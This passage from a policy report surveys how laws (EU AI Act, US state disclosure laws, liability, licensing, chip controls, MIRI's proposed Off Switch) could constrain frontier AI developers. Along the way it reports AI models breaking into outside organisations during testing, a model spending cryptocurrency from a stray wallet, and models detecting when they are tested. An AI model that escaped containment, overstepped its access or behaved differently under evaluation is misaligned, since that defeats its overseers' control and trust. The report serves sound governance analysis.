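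Neither law prescribes a particular method, so the table shows only how much pressure each could apply.

Officials also need a rule they can enforce, and people who work on AI safety have to supply much of what goes into it:

| Kind of law | What a safety group has to supply | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to test and disclose | A test whose result says something about the danger | Companies publish paperwork |
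| Liability and insurance | A precaution that works, and a way to measure how much | Courts can't say what the company should have done, and insurers charge everyone the same |
| Licence | A pass mark that a safe model can reach and a dangerous one can't | Officials approve everything, refuse everything, or improvise |
| Control of computing hardware | A way to tell dangerous computing from harmless computing | The law can only count chips |
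| Halt | A way to check that everyone has stopped, and a condition for starting again | Someone cheats, or nobody knows when to end it |

### Duties to test and disclose

The EU has the strongest law in force. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office has enforced rules that require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to deal with several risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control as one of these risks.

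*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three escalating powers. The AI Office can demand documents, then test a model itself with access to the source code, and finally require changes to the model or its withdrawal. It can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access, so a leading developer that is unconcerned about safety can't avoid oversight by refusing to cooperate.

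The first investigations will probably concern OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders do call the danger serious. In the summer of 2026, models from both companies broke into outside organisations during testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, and that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Bloomberg reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* that the Commission plans to open proceedings in December or January. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission has said publicly only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

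The EU's AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers think this means it does not cover testing. Bloomberg's sources said the break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the exemption covers everything a company does before release, a leading developer could build a dangerous model and use it internally for months without violating the Act.

The AI Office also has to know what to look for. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, points out that officials have little experience to draw on and no scientific consensus on how to prevent large-scale harm. Christoph adds that the unit in charge is small and few outside experts are qualified to evaluate these models.

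Safety researchers can help directly through the AI Act's scientific panel, whose 60 independent experts can alert the AI Office to a risk and so prompt it to evaluate a model. The European Commission says the panel held a special meeting on October 9 about loss of control and whether people can still monitor models.

The EU delayed another part of the AI Act, which covers "high-risk" uses of AI such as deciding whom to hire, when technical standards were missing. Companies would normally show that they comply by meeting those standards, but only 15 of the 45 planned had come out by October 2025, according to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs*. The alliance, an industry group, wanted the delay. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up* gives the new starting dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those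 built into regulated products. A leading developer that wanted to avoid frontier rules could also use missing standards to argue for a delay, so a safety group that wants a duty to test should have the test ready before the law passes.

American states have mostly chosen to require disclosure. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws start in January 2027. All three require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Illinois also requires annual independent audits, starting in 2028 according to Tam's *United States*.

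These laws make voluntary safety frameworks compulsory, but they let each company decide most of what its framework says. A company that sees little danger can set its thresholds high and still comply. Reporting deadlines help only with incidents a company has noticed, and OpenAI took more than two months to notice that one of its models had spent cryptocurrency from a stray wallet.

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California originally wanted safety and liability provisions but gave them up after the technology industry lobbied against them. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the state recommended new legislation with safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers, and ways for the state to respond to emergencies.

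President Trump told foreign leaders on November 19 that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. His administration prefers voluntary safeguards. Members of both parties have proposed compulsory audits and ways to shut down dangerous systems, but Congress has not passed any of these bills.

The federal government may also weaken the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force solely to challenge them. A bill called the FRONTIER Act would bar new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, though one of its two sponsors now wants stronger state laws to survive. All three state laws already let developers meet some duties by following a substantially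 equivalent federal standard (Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026)).

### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens. Courts often ask whether the company took reasonable care, so a safety group can strengthen liability by demonstrating an effective, affordable precaution. Any company that skipped it would look careless. If no such precaution exists, a company can argue that nobody could have done better.

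A company also can't pay more than it has. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cause $100 billion of harm, but the company responsible could pay only $20 billion before going bankrupt. A precaution costing $500 million a year would halve the chance. It would save society $1 billion a year on average but save the company only $200 million, so the company won't buy it.

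Compulsory insurance could change that. Suppose the company must insure itself for a further $60 billion, and the insurer charges the expected loss. The precaution cuts the premium from $1.2 billion to $600 million. Including the original $200 million, the company saves $800 million, so the precaution is worth buying. But if the insurer can't tell whether the precaution works, it charges the same premium either way, and the company saves only the original $200 million.

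*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurance reduces harm overall. Insurance by itself makes companies less careful, because someone else pays for the damage. An insurer can outweigh this effect by inspecting its customers, refusing to cover reckless ones, or paying for safety research. Insurers have also failed to do this, by underpricing risks to win customers or encouraging box-ticking.

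For frontier AI, Trout recommends requiring a few major developers to insure against only the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude, through a single specialised insurer. Ideally the insurer would be a mutual, owned jointly by the developers, and the law would stop a company from insuring itself through a subsidiary. Careful developers would then have a financial reason to watch an unconcerned one, because they would help pay for any disaster it caused. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.

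No insurance payment can make up for human extinction. At best, an insurer could require precautions against smaller disasters that also reduce the risk of extinction.

A recent lawsuit asks a court to intervene before harm occurs. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* reports that non-profits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on November 12, 2026, using California's laws against unfair business practices to try to block further development of the most advanced models.

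Their evidence includes statements by the companies' own leaders about the threat to humanity. They would have less to quote from a leader who had always denied the danger. The judge would also need something more specific than a general warning, such as evidence about particular models and a condition the companies could meet to resume work. Safety researchers would have to supply both.

### Licences

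Under the AI Act, a company can sell a model until the Commission objects. A licensing system would instead require the company to show that the model is safe enough before training or releasing it. This suits the case of an unconcerned leader well, because officials would no longer have to prove danger. But licensing needs a reliable safety test, which is much harder to build when models can detect when they are being tested.

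In June 2026, the US government restricted two AI models in a way that resembled licensing without a published test. It used export controls to order Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two of the company's most capable models. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers on June 12, according to Greenberg Traurig (2026). ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* explains that the company had no way to check its users' nationality. About three weeks later, the government lifted most of the restrictions after Anthropic added safeguards and agreed to look for security risks.

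A government that opposes robust regulation took two leading models off the market almost overnight. That should encourage anyone who doubts that governments can act quickly against a leading developer. But it was a poor precedent for licensing, because other developers couldn't learn from it what requirements their own systems would have to meet.

The order also applied to a company that had publicized the danger itself. Fortune (2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who thought a company that keeps calling its own product a weapon should expect a government to believe it eventually.

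### Computing hardware

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which are much easier for a government to detect than a new algorithm. The government can limit who buys the chips or how many anyone may use together. These limits work even if safety theory is far from ready and the developer disagrees with them.

A limit on chips becomes weaker as methods improve. Suppose a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today and that number falls by two-thirds every year. After four years it needs only about 1,200, so a limit of 100,000 would no longer prevent it. The safety group has to keep estimating how little computing is enough to be dangerous. If it can't, the government must either set the limit very low and block a lot of harmless work, or accept that some dangerous projects will stay below the limit.

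The United States currently uses chip controls mainly to stay ahead of China, and it does not apply them very consistently. It has repeatedly loosened them, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

### MIRI's off switch

MIRI, which gave up on its own effort to finish the theory of safe AI, now wants governments to be able to stop all AI developers. Its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), calls the necessary technology, laws and institutions an "Off Switch". Governments would build it first and decide later whether to use it.

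This makes it easier to win government support for the Off Switch than for a halt. A government that doubts AI could escape human control may still worry about terrorists using it, and the ability to find and shut down large AI projects would help with both risks.

The agenda divides a halt into three stages: a response to emergencies, such as an AI that has escaped from its developer; a pause of months or years; and a moratorium that could last for decades. MIRI lists about 400 research questions, including how to monitor known data centres and what governments could control besides chips and security. It admits that plans for an Off Switch still lack a detailed target design.

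MIRI compares a halt with three other ways the world might handle advanced AI, and rates the risks of each:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US government project to build superintelligence first | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, much as now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
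| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These are MIRI's own judgements, and they follow mainly from how it describes each scenario. The first row describes a halt that works, but a halt that some country secretly broke might look more like the second or fourth row. The comparison therefore shows how valuable a working halt would be, not how likely a halt is to work.

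Governments have agreed to give up dangerous technology before. The Biological Weapons Convention bans a class of weapons, and the Montreal Protocol phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. MIRI concedes that AI is a harder case, because it will be extremely useful up to the point where its development has to stop, and the computers used to develop it also do harmless work.

The condition for ending a halt is also vague. MIRI wants it to last until the field has "justified confidence" that progress can resume without catastrophic risk. If nobody can turn that into a test, governments will probably end the halt when they lose patience.

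### A race between states

A halt needs at least the United States and China to take part. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) argues that a race between them would be dangerous because the United States might lose, the race might cause a war, or both countries might lose control of what they built.

War could start because neither side would know how strong the other was. An AI system's abilities are harder to assess than the size of a missile arsenal. If one country thought its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, it might attack first, or hand more of its nuclear decisions to machines so it could respond faster.

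Rendall and colleagues think that China is not obviously racing towards superintelligence, at least in public, and that Americans have done the most to spread the idea that it is. If the United States acts on that idea, it may start such a race itself. China's recent announcements give their view some support. On November 3 its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. But these standards don't exist yet, and a government can promise standards while it races.

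The paper urges caution about a worldwide ban, because it would be hard to verify and better algorithms would eventually undermine it. It presents shared safety research as more promising. No country wants a rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share its safety solutions. During the Cold War, for example, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

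Rendall and colleagues expect that if one state solved alignment and shared the answer, others would probably adopt it. The Cold War example supports this only for solutions that sacrifice little performance. A lock on a warhead doesn't make the warhead less powerful, whereas an alignment method might make an AI slower or less capable. A government as unconcerned as some companies could also refuse to accept that loss.

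### Do the rules reach only careful companies?

The Commission learned of the summer's break-ins partly because the companies disclosed them. If disclosure leads to investigations, a leader unconcerned about safety has a reason not to disclose break-ins.

Suppose reporting an incident costs a company $50 million in lawyers and lost business, and a hidden incident has a 10% chance of becoming public. If it does, the company pays the same $50 million plus a fine. Reporting is cheaper on average only if the fine is above $450 million. New York's maximum fine is less than 1% of that amount, while the EU's maximum for the company in the first example is more than three times that amount.

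Better detection deters violations as well as bigger fines do. If the chance of discovery rose to 50%, a $50 million fine would be enough. The EU has set up a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers to report violations, and California's law protects whistleblowers. A few concerned staff could therefore do more by reporting violations under these laws than by arguing with their employer.

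The EU can also scrutinize developers who haven't signed its voluntary code of practice more closely. Christoph notes that these developers, of which Meta is the most prominent, can expect more requests for information.

### Do the rules suit the incumbents?

Large companies can afford lawyers and evaluators more easily than small ones, and slower AI development would protect their lead. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate that the best open models, many of them Chinese and cheaper to use, are only about four months behind the closed American ones. Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, finds the timing of the American companies' request for a slowdown suspicious, though she also thinks they are genuinely worried.

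Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute sensibly concludes from this that governments should worry about safety but not let the companies define it. The industry's lobbying to weaken a safety law in California also complicates the objection, because it shows that companies don't always want strict rules, even when the rules would hurt smaller competitors more.

New York's law covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to spare small companies. But Safe Superintelligence planned to sell nothing until it had built a superintelligence, so a company like it could complete an extremely dangerous project without reaching that threshold. A threshold based on computing power or tested abilities would cover such a company, which is another reason to develop good tests.

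### Rivals abroad and state power

A national law may let a foreign developer that doesn't have to obey it take the lead. The EU partly avoids this because its rules apply to any company that sells AI there, wherever it is based. But the rules can't stop a foreign government from using a model in its own country. They also annoy the United States, which has treated earlier European action against American technology companies as an attack on its commercial interests.

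Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed in 2024 that the United States race ahead and then use part of its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes the government would want to do that, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence is aligned. Putting the government in the lead therefore doesn't solve the problem of a leader unconcerned about safety. It may also give a few officials more power than anyone could take back, and an American monopoly could lead to dictatorship in the United States.

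A similar objection to MIRI's Off Switch is that whoever controls it could use it to keep AI for themselves. MIRI replies that countries should build it together, under a treaty with the same rules for everyone, before any one country is strong enough to impose its own rules. MIRI still rates the risk of lasting tyranny under a halt as medium, no lower than under light regulation.
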